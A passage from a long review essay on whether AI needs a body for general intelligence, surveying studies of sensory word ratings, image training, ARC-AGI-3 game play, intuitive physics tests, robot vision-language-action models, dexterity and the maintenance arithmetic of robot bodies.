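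GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but the text-only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also made judgements of pitch, loudness and colour that correlated with people's at above 0.6. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) mentions earlier evidence that the internal states of text-only models partly reflect how similar colours look to people.

Text also contains a good deal of geography. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), researchers ran place names through Llama-2 models and fitted a simple formula that turned the activity inside the network into a latitude and longitude. The formula also worked for places left out of the fitting, so the researchers concluded that the network contains information about where places are, though they warned that it may not use this information. In *How does a blind model see the earth*, a blogger tested models more directly by asking whether one point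 after another on the globe was land or water, then drew an imperfect world map from the answers.

### Words rated by sense and by body part

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of concepts. They used two existing collections of ratings:

- **The Glasgow Norms**, in which 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. Xu and colleagues used seven of these qualities, which they call non-sensorimotor.
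- **The Lancaster Norms**, in which 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts. For the word "flower", one question is how much people experience it by smelling, and another is how much they experience it by moving their torso.

About 4,442 words appear in both. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to four models from 2023. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images. When the questions concerned the senses or movement, the models kept replying that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how much humans experience each thing. The study therefore measures what the models have learned about human experience, not whether they have any experience themselves.

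The models did best on the qualities least tied to the body. GPT-3.5's ratings of a word's pleasantness correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4's at 0.93. For actions with the feet and legs, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.58, according to an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

People disagree about these ratings too, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with an individual person as closely as another person did. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no sign that the model did worse.

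| Type of quality | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

Only GPT-4 matched people on any of the sensory or motor qualities. The gap remained when Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete each word was. It also appeared in how words relate to one another, such as whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses". On that measure, the GPT models were much weaker on movement than on the senses, while the Google models were about equally weak on both.

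Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may have been hardest because people seldom write about which muscles they use, or because concepts of movement depend more on having moved. If the first reason is right, better information would close the gap, and the model would not need a body.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, GPT-4o-mini, extra training on people's sensorimotor ratings of some words and then tested it on others. Its agreement with people about how the new words relate to one another rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although it had gained no new senses. Training on Dutch ratings raised its agreement on English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

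This suggests that much of the gap came from missing or poorly used information. That information still came from people with bodies, so this is another case of second-hand grounding. The model may also have learned more about how people fill in this kind of questionnaire than about bodies. When Wu and colleagues trained it on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format, its ratings improved much less.

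A model can also learn something about human experience but not mention it unless asked. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns such as "justice". People often mention feelings, but the models did so less and gave more words that are merely associated with the noun. The best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the same models to rate words directly for emotion, touch and other qualities. On this task the models came closer to people, with the best reaching 0.76 against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better.

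These results are good evidence that models organize concepts differently from people, as Lakoff and Johnson would expect of anything without a human body. But they are weak evidence that the difference limits general intelligence, because a system that doesn't associate the word "art" with awe may still be able to run a gallery.

### What images add

GPT-4's ratings of words were much closer to human ratings than GPT-3.5's were on some qualities. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a word is to imagine, and from 0.27 to 0.76 for how much people experience a thing by sight. Xu and colleagues asked whether training on images explained this improvement. If it did, the improvement should be greatest for qualities that go together with sight in human ratings. How closely a quality was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement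 over GPT-3.5, but only 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has published few details. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements of colour had improved by about as much as its judgements of pitch, taste and consonants, none of which appear in pictures. They thought richer training on text was a more likely cause than images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that handles only text, did about as well as GPT-4, which makes it harder to credit images with the improvement.

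A fairer test compares a text model with the same model after further training on images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, or whether people's elbows are higher than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. Across four pairs of models, those with image training scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The best of all the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, and people scored 86%. Nearly all the models did worst on the visual questions, especially those that involve picturing a shape or a body in space.

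Image training seems to help a little more with spatial problems. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) describes scenes to models in words, so even the image-trained models have no picture to look at. In two of its comparisons, the image-trained versions scored 45.5% and 42.1%, while the versions without image training scored 42.6% and 37.9%. Letting a model reason before it answered made a bigger difference. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also finds that image-trained models are better at working out what someone would see after turning round, but overall performance was poor.

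These comparisons are only weak evidence for giving a machine its own senses. They mostly involve small models that learned from text first and images later, so a model that learned from both together from the start might benefit more.

### An exam and a game

The newest models give a better idea of how much general ability a system can have without a body. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

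Someone who thinks intelligence needs a body could accept this result without much difficulty. A mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs to know, and nothing changes while the solver thinks. Solving one is among Kirsh's tasks about things that are not there. Chalmers's pure thinker, which has no senses, could in principle prove theorems too.

An interactive game is a better test because it requires a sensorimotor loop. Fellous and colleagues expect an agent to understand its environment by exploring and changing it, and a player without instructions has to do that. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests of general intelligence, built such games for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They use no language and require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. A player has to press buttons, see what happens, work out the rules and the goal, and then make a plan. The games are also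 unfamiliar, so a player can't rely on having read about them. People can solve all of them, but the best AI models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the software that connected it to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all models alike and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory system to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. It reached 99.9% on that harness at a lower reasoning setting. Most of Astra's shortfall on the Standard harness therefore came from lacking a good way to remember its own thinking, which has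 little to do with having a body.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of actions they needed on each level. With OpenAI's memory system and its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

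Astra's play also bears on the argument between Brooks and Kirsh. Brooks wanted robots to use the world as its own model, but Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic one. A typical note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. When ARC Prize let it write programs as well, it tackled a maze with moving guards by writing separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols. It then checked their predictions against what happened in the game. The people in the study had no such tools, so that part of the test isn't a fair comparison with them, but it shows an agent using the internal models and plans that Brooks thought robots could do without.

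The games are much simpler than a kitchen. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing changes until the player acts. ARC Prize says the test does not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Still, anyone who thinks exploring, working out causes and planning all require a physical body has to explain how Astra does them in these games.

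Astra's scores show that a system can learn to play unfamiliar games without ever having had a physical body, but they don't show that text is enough. Leading models also train on images and practise in interactive software, and OpenAI promotes Astra's skill at operating computers and browsing the web. Astra may owe much of its success at the games to that practice, which would support the idea that intelligence needs a sensorimotor loop. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers would have to train one model on text alone and another on text plus interaction, with everything else equal, and test both on the same unfamiliar games.

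### Watching a ball roll behind a screen

Models have had more trouble with ordinary objects on video. Infants look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists time their looking to find out what they expect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains how researchers adapt this method to AI. A model predicts what a video will show next, and researchers treat the size of its error as surprise. If the model has learned that hidden objects still exist, its error should be larger when a ball rolls behind a screen and vanishes than when the ball comes out the other side.

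On IntPhys, an early test of this kind, people asked to pick the impossible video from each pair were wrong between 12.5% and 30% of the time, depending on the type of event. According to *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), a model called V-JEPA did as well or better. It had learned by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos, without handling objects or being taught the rules of physics.

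A harder version gave a very different result. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses more complicated scenes, some filmed with a moving camera, to test four principles:

- objects continue to exist when something hides them;
- they don't change into something else;
- they move along continuous paths;
- they don't pass through one another.

As of August 2025, most models scored about 50% on IntPhys 2, no better than guessing, while people scored nearly perfectly. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) points out that models can partly solve many video tests from superficial clues, such as how a scene looks or moves in general. V-JEPA's earlier success may have depended partly on such clues. The IntPhys 2 scores are more than a year old, and the models that now do well at ARC-AGI-3 might do better.

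Spatial reasoning from images shows a similar weakness. Models still struggled with mental rotation, seeing a scene from someone else's position and working out how a mechanism moves, according to *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (2025). Part of the cause may be how engineers feed images into models. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) explains that many models cut a picture into patches and read them in a single line, which can lose track of which patch was above which. Alam and colleagues improved spatial reasoning on several tests by changing how the model processed images, without giving it a body.

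Models solve spatial problems better when someone has already put them into symbols. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a comparison in which text-only models solved mazes and map problems from written descriptions better than image-trained models did from pictures of the same content. This may help explain how a model can do so well at ARC-AGI-3, whose games consist of coloured shapes at definite coordinates. These are easy to write down, unlike the exact shape of a crumpled towel.

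Failures at physics and spatial reasoning are therefore a real gap in what these systems can do, but the cause could be poor model design, too little video or the lack of a chance to move things themselves. Research on infants offers some evidence against the last explanation. Psychologists have found signs that babies of three or four months, who cannot yet crawl and can hardly grasp anything, expect hidden objects to go on existing. But these babies can already turn their heads and follow objects with their eyes, and they may have inherited some of this expectation.

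### Learning from as few words as a child

Models also need far more text than people do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. LeCun might say that children make up the difference with what they see. If so, adding pictures to a child-sized amount of text should help a model learn.

The BabyLM competitions come closest to testing this. The main tracks limit teams to 10 million or 100 million words. At Frank's upper estimate of a million words a month, a child would need more than eight years to hear 100 million. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), models trained on these small amounts came close to human scores on a test of grammar, and having ten times as much text made only a modest difference. In another track, teams could add material other than language, but their models tended to do worse than those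 in the 10-million-word track.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports that teams in the image track could use any number of images but had to keep their text under 100 million words, and that no entry beat the baseline models. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) addresses a related problem: how to train a small model on images without making it worse at language.

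These results count against the idea that adding pictures will make today's models learn language as efficiently as children, but they don't show much about children's senses. The organizers' suggested data for the second competition paired half of the text with images, mostly captioned photographs from the web. Captions counted toward the word limit, so a team that used this data gave up stories and conversation for descriptions of photographs. By contrast, a child sees a continuous scene from a viewpoint it controls, and hears people talk about what is happening in it. The organizers of the first competition concluded only that current designs don't make efficient use of several kinds of input at once.

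The gap between children and models could have causes other than the senses. Children born blind don't need to hear thousands of times more words than sighted children to learn to talk, so sight can't be essential to learning language efficiently. Touch and hearing might still be enough to give children their advantage.

Evolution may have contributed a great deal. A model begins training with random connections, whereas a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. But the human genome limits how much knowledge a child can inherit directly. Each of its roughly 3 billion letters is one of four, so it holds about 750 megabytes, much of which has nothing to do with the brain. That is far less than the 20 terabytes of text in LeCun's calculation. So evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning and a tendency to notice the right things than a large store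 of facts.

If so, engineers might be able to match it by improving the learning method. Another difference is that children ask questions, try out words and get replies, while a language model in its main phase of training predicts text it had no part in choosing. A program could learn through conversation without a body, so this explanation supports the need for interaction more than the need for a body.

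No experiment has separated these explanations. To do so, an experiment would need to train every learner on the same words with the same method, but give some only the text, others a camera as well, and others a body they could control. Existing results suggest that the method matters, because changing the kind or amount of data has so far made less difference than one might expect.

The gap also matters less once a model has finished training. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Training on 20,000 years' worth of reading looks like a serious failure by that standard, but people also bring years of experience to a new game, and Astra needed fewer actions than they did to learn one. The fairest comparison may be between an adult and a trained model, with training treated as the counterpart of childhood and evolution. The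 cost of training would remain a practical problem, but the model would already be ahead, at least in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

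## Whether robot experience makes AI more general

If AI models fall short of general intelligence because they lack bodily experience, giving them some should improve abilities that have nothing to do with robots. For instance, a model that practised packing boxes might get better at geometry. Engineers have been training language models on robot data since 2023, so there is now some evidence, but most of it shows the reverse effect, that training on text and pictures from the web makes robots much more capable.

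### What robots gain from the web

In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind took networks that could already answer questions about pictures and trained them further on a mixture of web data and recordings of robots working in an office kitchen. They wrote each robot movement as a string of whole numbers, so the networks could produce movements the same way they produced words. Most of the numbers stood for one of 256 positions on a scale. If a scale covered 20 centimetres of sideways movement, neighbouring positions would be a little under a millimetre apart.

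RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were missing from the robot recordings, compared with 32% for an earlier model that had learned mainly from robot demonstrations. When told to pick up the extinct animal, a robot running RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur, which required knowledge from the web. But Brohan and colleagues acknowledged that web data had not taught the robot any new movements. It could reach for the dinosaur because people had shown it how to reach for other things.

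RT-2 gave vision-language-action models their name. Current ones work in much the same way, which *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) sets out:

1. The robot's cameras supply pictures, sensors in its joints report the position of its limbs, and a person gives an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".
2. A network that has already learned from images and text on the internet converts all this into vectors.
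3. Another component, the action head, converts the vectors into a chunk, which is a short series of movements.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

The network learns by imitation. Engineers show it recordings of robots doing a task, usually steered by a person, and adjust it until the movements it produces resemble the recorded ones. Some models, such as RT-2, generate movements one number at a time. Others, according to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), use methods such as flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them all together into a smooth movement.

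In 2025 robots running π0.5, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The model had learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 other homes, as well as from web data and data from other kinds of robot. A version trained without the web data did noticeably worse with unfamiliar kinds of object. This is consistent with the model learning what objects are mainly from the web and how to move them from other robots.

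The scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* suggest the same division. They measure how far a robot got in its tasks, not how often it finished them.

| What was unfamiliar | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 |
| How the scene looked | 0.81 |
| The instruction | 0.76 |
| The task | 0.70 |
| The movements | 0.54 |

A strange-looking room hardly affected the robot, but having to move in a new way did.

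Robot recordings also account for most of the improvement in an experiment from *UniWAM* (2026). Training on them before the final stage raised a model's average success rate from 46% to 68%, and adding first-person videos of people and questions about pictures raised it to 72%.

Google DeepMind has released two further models since July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* claims that Gemini Robotics 2 can complete various tasks it has not trained on. But Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* points out that the model had trained on every task in the launch video, so the video is not evidence for the claim, though the claim may still be true.

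Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, ran a humanoid robot in two Mercedes-Benz factories. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. DeepMind reported that it succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The pilot covered one job and followed some weeks of extra training. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, stressed that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of tasks. The 96% is therefore evidence of how well a robot can learn a job, but much weaker evidence of how general it is.

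### What general reasoning gains from robots

The decisive test is to train a model further on robot data and then re-evaluate it on tasks unrelated to robots. Few researchers have done this, and most of them found that the model got worse at those tasks.

In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL, only on robot movements. Its score on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. This is an extreme case of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training alters the connections that stored what a network had already learned. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary questions about pictures into the training did not prevent the loss.

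*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, with the model its developers built it from. OpenVLA was much worse at recognizing traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols. It could still recognize colours, probably because tasks like fetching a red cup train it to tell them apart.

Engineers can limit the damage. *Actions as Language* (2025) described movements in ordinary words and adjusted only a small set of added connections, and the model lost little of its ability to answer questions about pictures. *Bring Back Language to Actions* repairs a robot model after training by combining its connections with those of the original model.

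*Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that one robot-oriented model matched or slightly exceeded the model it was built from on general tests. Bodily experience can't explain this result, because the model learned to plan paths through a scene from pictures, without moving anything, and its training also included general questions about images.

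There is no good evidence yet that robot data improves general reasoning. These experiments don't rule it out, because training a model only on tax law would probably make it forget things too. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on robot data and another on an equal amount of equally narrow data of a different kind, then test both on the same exams and unfamiliar games. It would also need larger models, because the models in these studies were small enough that a little new training could displace much of what they had learned.

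Another limitation of the robot data is that a model copying recordings of a person steering a robot learns from movements it didn't choose, somewhat like the carried kittens in Held and Hein's carousel. Anyone who thinks acting for oneself is what matters could say these experiments never tested that claim.

*Play to Generalize* (2025) comes closest to a positive result. It rewarded a model for doing well at simple arcade-style games such as Snake. The model improved at mathematics problems that come with pictures, although its extra training contained no mathematics, and it kept its general visual abilities. Training on more kinds of games helped more. Unlike the robot models, this one chose its own moves and learned from the results, so the experiment supports the third step of the ladder, a sensorimotor loop. However, the model's "body" was only a few squares on a grid, and the games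 may also have taught careful step-by-step reasoning, which a model could practise without a body, for example on crosswords.

An earlier experiment, *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023), trained language models on records of activity in a simulated world. Researchers turned the records into written exercises, such as planning a chore or keeping track of where objects are. The models then did better on related problems, but those problems required much the same knowledge as the exercises. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn household facts from a simulation, but doesn't show that these facts help with anything else.

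### One model in many bodies

In 2023, Google DeepMind and 33 academic laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot for *Open X-Embodiment*. In tests at five laboratories, a model trained on data from many of these robots was on average 50% more successful than the methods developed for each individual robot. Anyone who thinks intelligence is closely tied to one body should have expected a skill learned with one robot to be of little use to another.

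Moving to a new body has since become quicker. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that one of DeepMind's models can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors and joints. The main model controls both a humanoid with five-fingered hands and a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers.

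Robots can even learn from human bodies. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that adding videos of people to a robot's training nearly doubled its performance in situations where only the videos showed what to do. For example, the robot might have only ever packed eggs into cartons, while people in the videos sorted them by colour. The videos helped only if the model had first trained on enough different places, tasks and robots. With that variety, the network came to represent a human hand and a robot gripper in similar ways.

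These results fit poorly with the idea that a mind's concepts depend on the details of its body, since the same network can apply what it has learned about cups using either fingers or pincers. They also count against Fellous and colleagues' requirement that an intelligent agent keep its identity over time, because skill at handling objects can evidently come from dozens of robots in different buildings, none of which has to survive.

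The robot bodies in these experiments have a lot in common. Nearly all have cameras and one or two arms, because engineers designed them to do human jobs at human-sized tables. No one has shown that a model could transfer its skills to a very different body, such as an octopus's. Every skill also began with data from a body that acts, so the results don't show whether a model could learn to handle objects without such data.

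### Watching and playing

V-JEPA 2 shows how much a robot can gain from a model trained mostly on video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. Like its predecessor, which did well on IntPhys, it learned by predicting missing parts of the videos. The team then used less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to train another network to predict what each movement would do. In total, they used more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data.

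Assran and colleagues installed the resulting system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. They gave it a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a new place, and photographs of the stages in between. The system predicted the results of many possible movements, carried out the one it predicted would come closest to the photograph, and then took a new camera image before planning the next. It picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and its performance depended on the camera's position.

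This is good evidence that a system can learn much of what it needs to know about objects without touching them. LeCun could reasonably cite it to support his view that video contains what text leaves out. It doesn't quite show that action is unnecessary, because the system learned from the 62 hours what its own movements would do. Much of the video shows people doing things on purpose, which may be more useful for learning than footage of scenery. Moving a cup is also much easier than running a kitchen.

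Other agents learn by acting in virtual worlds. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, is a Gemini language model with experience of three-dimensional video games. It receives the screen image and plays with a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that it came much closer to human performance than the first SIMA and could follow instructions in games it had never played. It could also improve by attempting tasks that another copy of Gemini set and judged.

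DeepMind also placed SIMA 2 in worlds that another model, Genie 3, generated from a description or a picture. Ma and Narayanan noted that building enough consistent environments by hand is hard, and generated worlds remove that practical obstacle. But a generated world can mislead an agent just as a badly programmed one can.

The most relevant finding is that SIMA 2 largely kept the reasoning ability of the Gemini model it came from. DeepMind presented this as a success, and it was, given the forgetting seen in robot models. But if virtual experience were what AI lacked for general intelligence, we would hope to see reasoning improve.

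### Why physical skills lag behind

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts long before they could perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution, much as Brooks did in 1991. He thought abstract reasoning feels harder than seeing only because it evolved more recently and people aren't very good at it yet.

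Part of the paradox has since weakened. Robots can do backflips and kung fu, but they still struggle to fold laundry and scramble eggs. In *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* (Rogers, 2026), Google DeepMind engineer Kanishka Rao explains that a robot needs to understand its own body to do a backflip, but needs to understand the world to cook eggs. Engineers can simulate a backflip millions of times because they know the robot's weight and the strength of its motors, but they know much less about any particular egg it will handle.

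The other common explanation for why machines lag at physical skills is a shortage of data, and it fits the recent history better. Machines learned to write once engineers could give them trillions of words. The largest training set in *UniWAM* contains 4,958 hours of robot data, less than a third of the time LeCun estimates a child has been awake by age four. If data is the obstacle, machines lag at physical skills for the same reason that a language model is weak in a language with few books, and the lag isn't evidence that there is anything special about bodies.

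At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, Zhang Jianzhong said that AI models for robots were at least five years behind language models. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) attributes the estimate to experts in its headline, but the figure is Zhang's. He gave two main reasons:

- **Size.** Most vision-language-action models have about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while language models reached the hundreds of billions years ago. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.
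- **Data.** Language models could draw on the whole internet, but someone has to collect data about the physical world, and flexible objects and changing light make the job harder.

Zhang runs Moore Threads, which makes processors for training AI models, and he predicted that the next breakthroughs would require thousands or tens of thousands of these processors. He may be right, but his company would benefit if robot makers believed him. Model size is also a poor measure of a delay, because a smaller model with better data can outperform a larger one.

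Other speakers had interests too. Xie Shaofeng, who heads a national committee on robot standards, said the industry needed standards. Xiong Youjun, whose state-backed centre distributes open-source robot technology, complained about incompatible systems. Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich disagreed with the emphasis on scale. His team's robots watch people slice bread and sort oranges, and are designed to infer the purpose of each action instead of copying it. Cheng thinks they can learn useful tasks this way with little data, though he too was promoting his own approach.

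*What "Safe Robot" Means*, by Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), reports that Jie Tan, a director of robotics at DeepMind, now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Three years earlier, he would have said probably not in his lifetime. DeepMind has as much incentive to be optimistic as Zhang has to call for more computing, and forecasts that change so much in three years are weak evidence of when robots will arrive. They do show that progress has surprised people in the field.

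### Fingers that can't feel

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data, and he doubts that more video will be enough. Video shows how a hand moves but not what it feels, and human dexterity depends on touch. The skin on the inside of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and strike a match once their fingertips were numbed.

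Brooks adds that speech and image recognition succeeded because of both data and the decades engineers had already spent learning to record sound and pictures and prepare them for a computer. Nobody has a comparable tradition of recording touch, so he thinks companies that rely on video will fail to produce dexterous robots. He has a commercial interest of his own, as a founder of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

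The best evidence against him so far comes from DeepMind. Parada describes Gemini Robotics 2 as a model that converts vision and language into motor control, and a robot running it can tie knots and screw in a light bulb. Version 2.5 can tie a bow on a gift box and move liquid with a pipette. Ribbon changes shape whenever anything pulls it, so a robot without a sense of touch ought to fail at handling it.

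But a video doesn't show how reliably a robot can do a task. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded only 44% of the time with a rubbish bag and 40% with a ziplock bag. DeepMind says that version 2.5's success rates are between 30% and 100% higher, depending on the task. If that applied to the ziplock bag, the robot would now seal it between 52% and 80% of the time. In November 2026, Rachman and colleagues still considered mechanical hands far less dexterous than human ones. So Brooks looks wrong if he meant that robots can't learn delicate tasks without touch data, but he may well be right that they can't do them as quickly and dependably as people.

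Even if he is right about all of it, the remedy would be better sensors and recordings of their readings. These would give robots richer senses of their own, which is the second step of the ladder. Numb fingertips made the person clumsier with the match but no less intelligent.

### A robot that passes the butter

A robot test that requires no dexterity can show whether language models lack other abilities that robots need. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The robot had no arms, and the models controlled it with simple commands such as driving forward, turning and taking a picture. The tasks included finding a package, working out which bag probably contained the butter, noticing that the person who wanted the butter had moved, and waiting until someone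 had picked it up.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average. People who controlled the same robot averaged 95%, and lost points mostly because they didn't wait for confirmation that someone had taken the butter. The models had the most trouble planning routes in several stages and understanding what the people around them needed. One kept turning on the spot until it lost track of which way it was facing.

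Weak fingers can't explain these failures, just as they can't explain the mistakes in Claude's instructions for making coffee. The failures are evidence for the view that text and pictures leave out something about being in a place. But all the models date from 2025, and newer ones might do much better on the butter task, as they have on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

Andon Labs also tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which DeepMind trained specifically to reason about physical space and robot tasks. It scored lower than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models may differ in size and other ways, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the specialized training did not produce the practical sense the job required.

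## How much upkeep a capable robot body needs

The robot vacuum cleaner in Andon Labs' butter test had wheels and a camera but no arms, so it had few parts that could break. A robot that could also open the fridge and butter the toast would need shoulders, elbows and fingers, with sensors to guide them. A versatile body needs many moving parts, and any of them can fail, so a robot body that can do what a human body does may need about as much care. This engineering argument for upkeep doesn't depend on vulnerability making a mind more intelligent, and it would apply equally to a robot that a person controlled.

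### How failures add up

The mean time between failures is a machine's average operating time between one breakdown and the next. If a machine stops whenever any part fails, and the parts fail independently at steady rates, engineers can add the rates:

failure rate of the machine = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

mean time between failures = 1 ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Each λ is the average number of times one part fails per hour. For example, a robot might have 40 joints, each running for an average of 20,000 hours between failures. One joint would then fail 1/20,000 = 0.00005 times an hour, and all 40 together would fail 0.002 times an hour, so the robot would stop every 500 hours on average. Although a single joint could run day and night for more than two years, the robot would break down after about ten weeks of ten-hour weekday shifts.

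The failure rate of real parts changes as they age. Some have defects and break early, which is why the American company Figure puts each new humanoid through thousands of squats and shoulder presses before shipping it, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. Others wear out, and *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists worn joints, fatigued cables and degraded seals among the things that limit how long a humanoid can run. Forty new joints might work with almost no trouble for 15,000 hours and then fail in quick succession. Over a long life the average would still be one replacement every 500 hours, but a mechanic who could detect the wear early might replace many joints in one planned stop.

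A robot can keep working after a part fails if it has a backup. Suppose each joint has two motors and can run on either, and a mechanic replaces a dead motor within a day. The robot now has 80 motors, so one fails about every 250 hours. But the chance that its partner fails during the same day is only about 1 in 830, so the robot would stop about once every 208,000 hours, though it would need twice as many repairs as with single motors. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the extra motors add weight, and a fall or a hot day can disable both motors in a pair.

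Graceful degradation, in which a damaged machine keeps working with reduced abilities, makes stoppages less frequent without requiring spare motors. If only the 12 leg joints are essential, the illustrative robot stops every 1,667 hours. When any other joint fails, the robot loses the use of a finger or an elbow but keeps working.

How long a repair takes matters as much as how often the robot needs one:

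share of time available = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

A robot that runs 500 hours between failures is available 98% of the time if each repair takes eight hours, but only 75% if each repair means a week at the factory. *Humanoid Factors* therefore recommends hands and sensor heads that owners can replace on site. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, imagines a worse case in which a robot has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. He thinks nobody could run a business with such a robot.

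### What a human body needs

Lee measures robots against the human body, which can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in a wide range of conditions. But the human body needs a great deal of upkeep. People sleep for about a third of their lives, eat several times a day, fall ill, and need years of care before they can do any work. The body does much of its own repair, such as healing a cut finger while the person keeps working. Teeth and worn cartilage recover much less well, so even human bodies need some outside maintenance.

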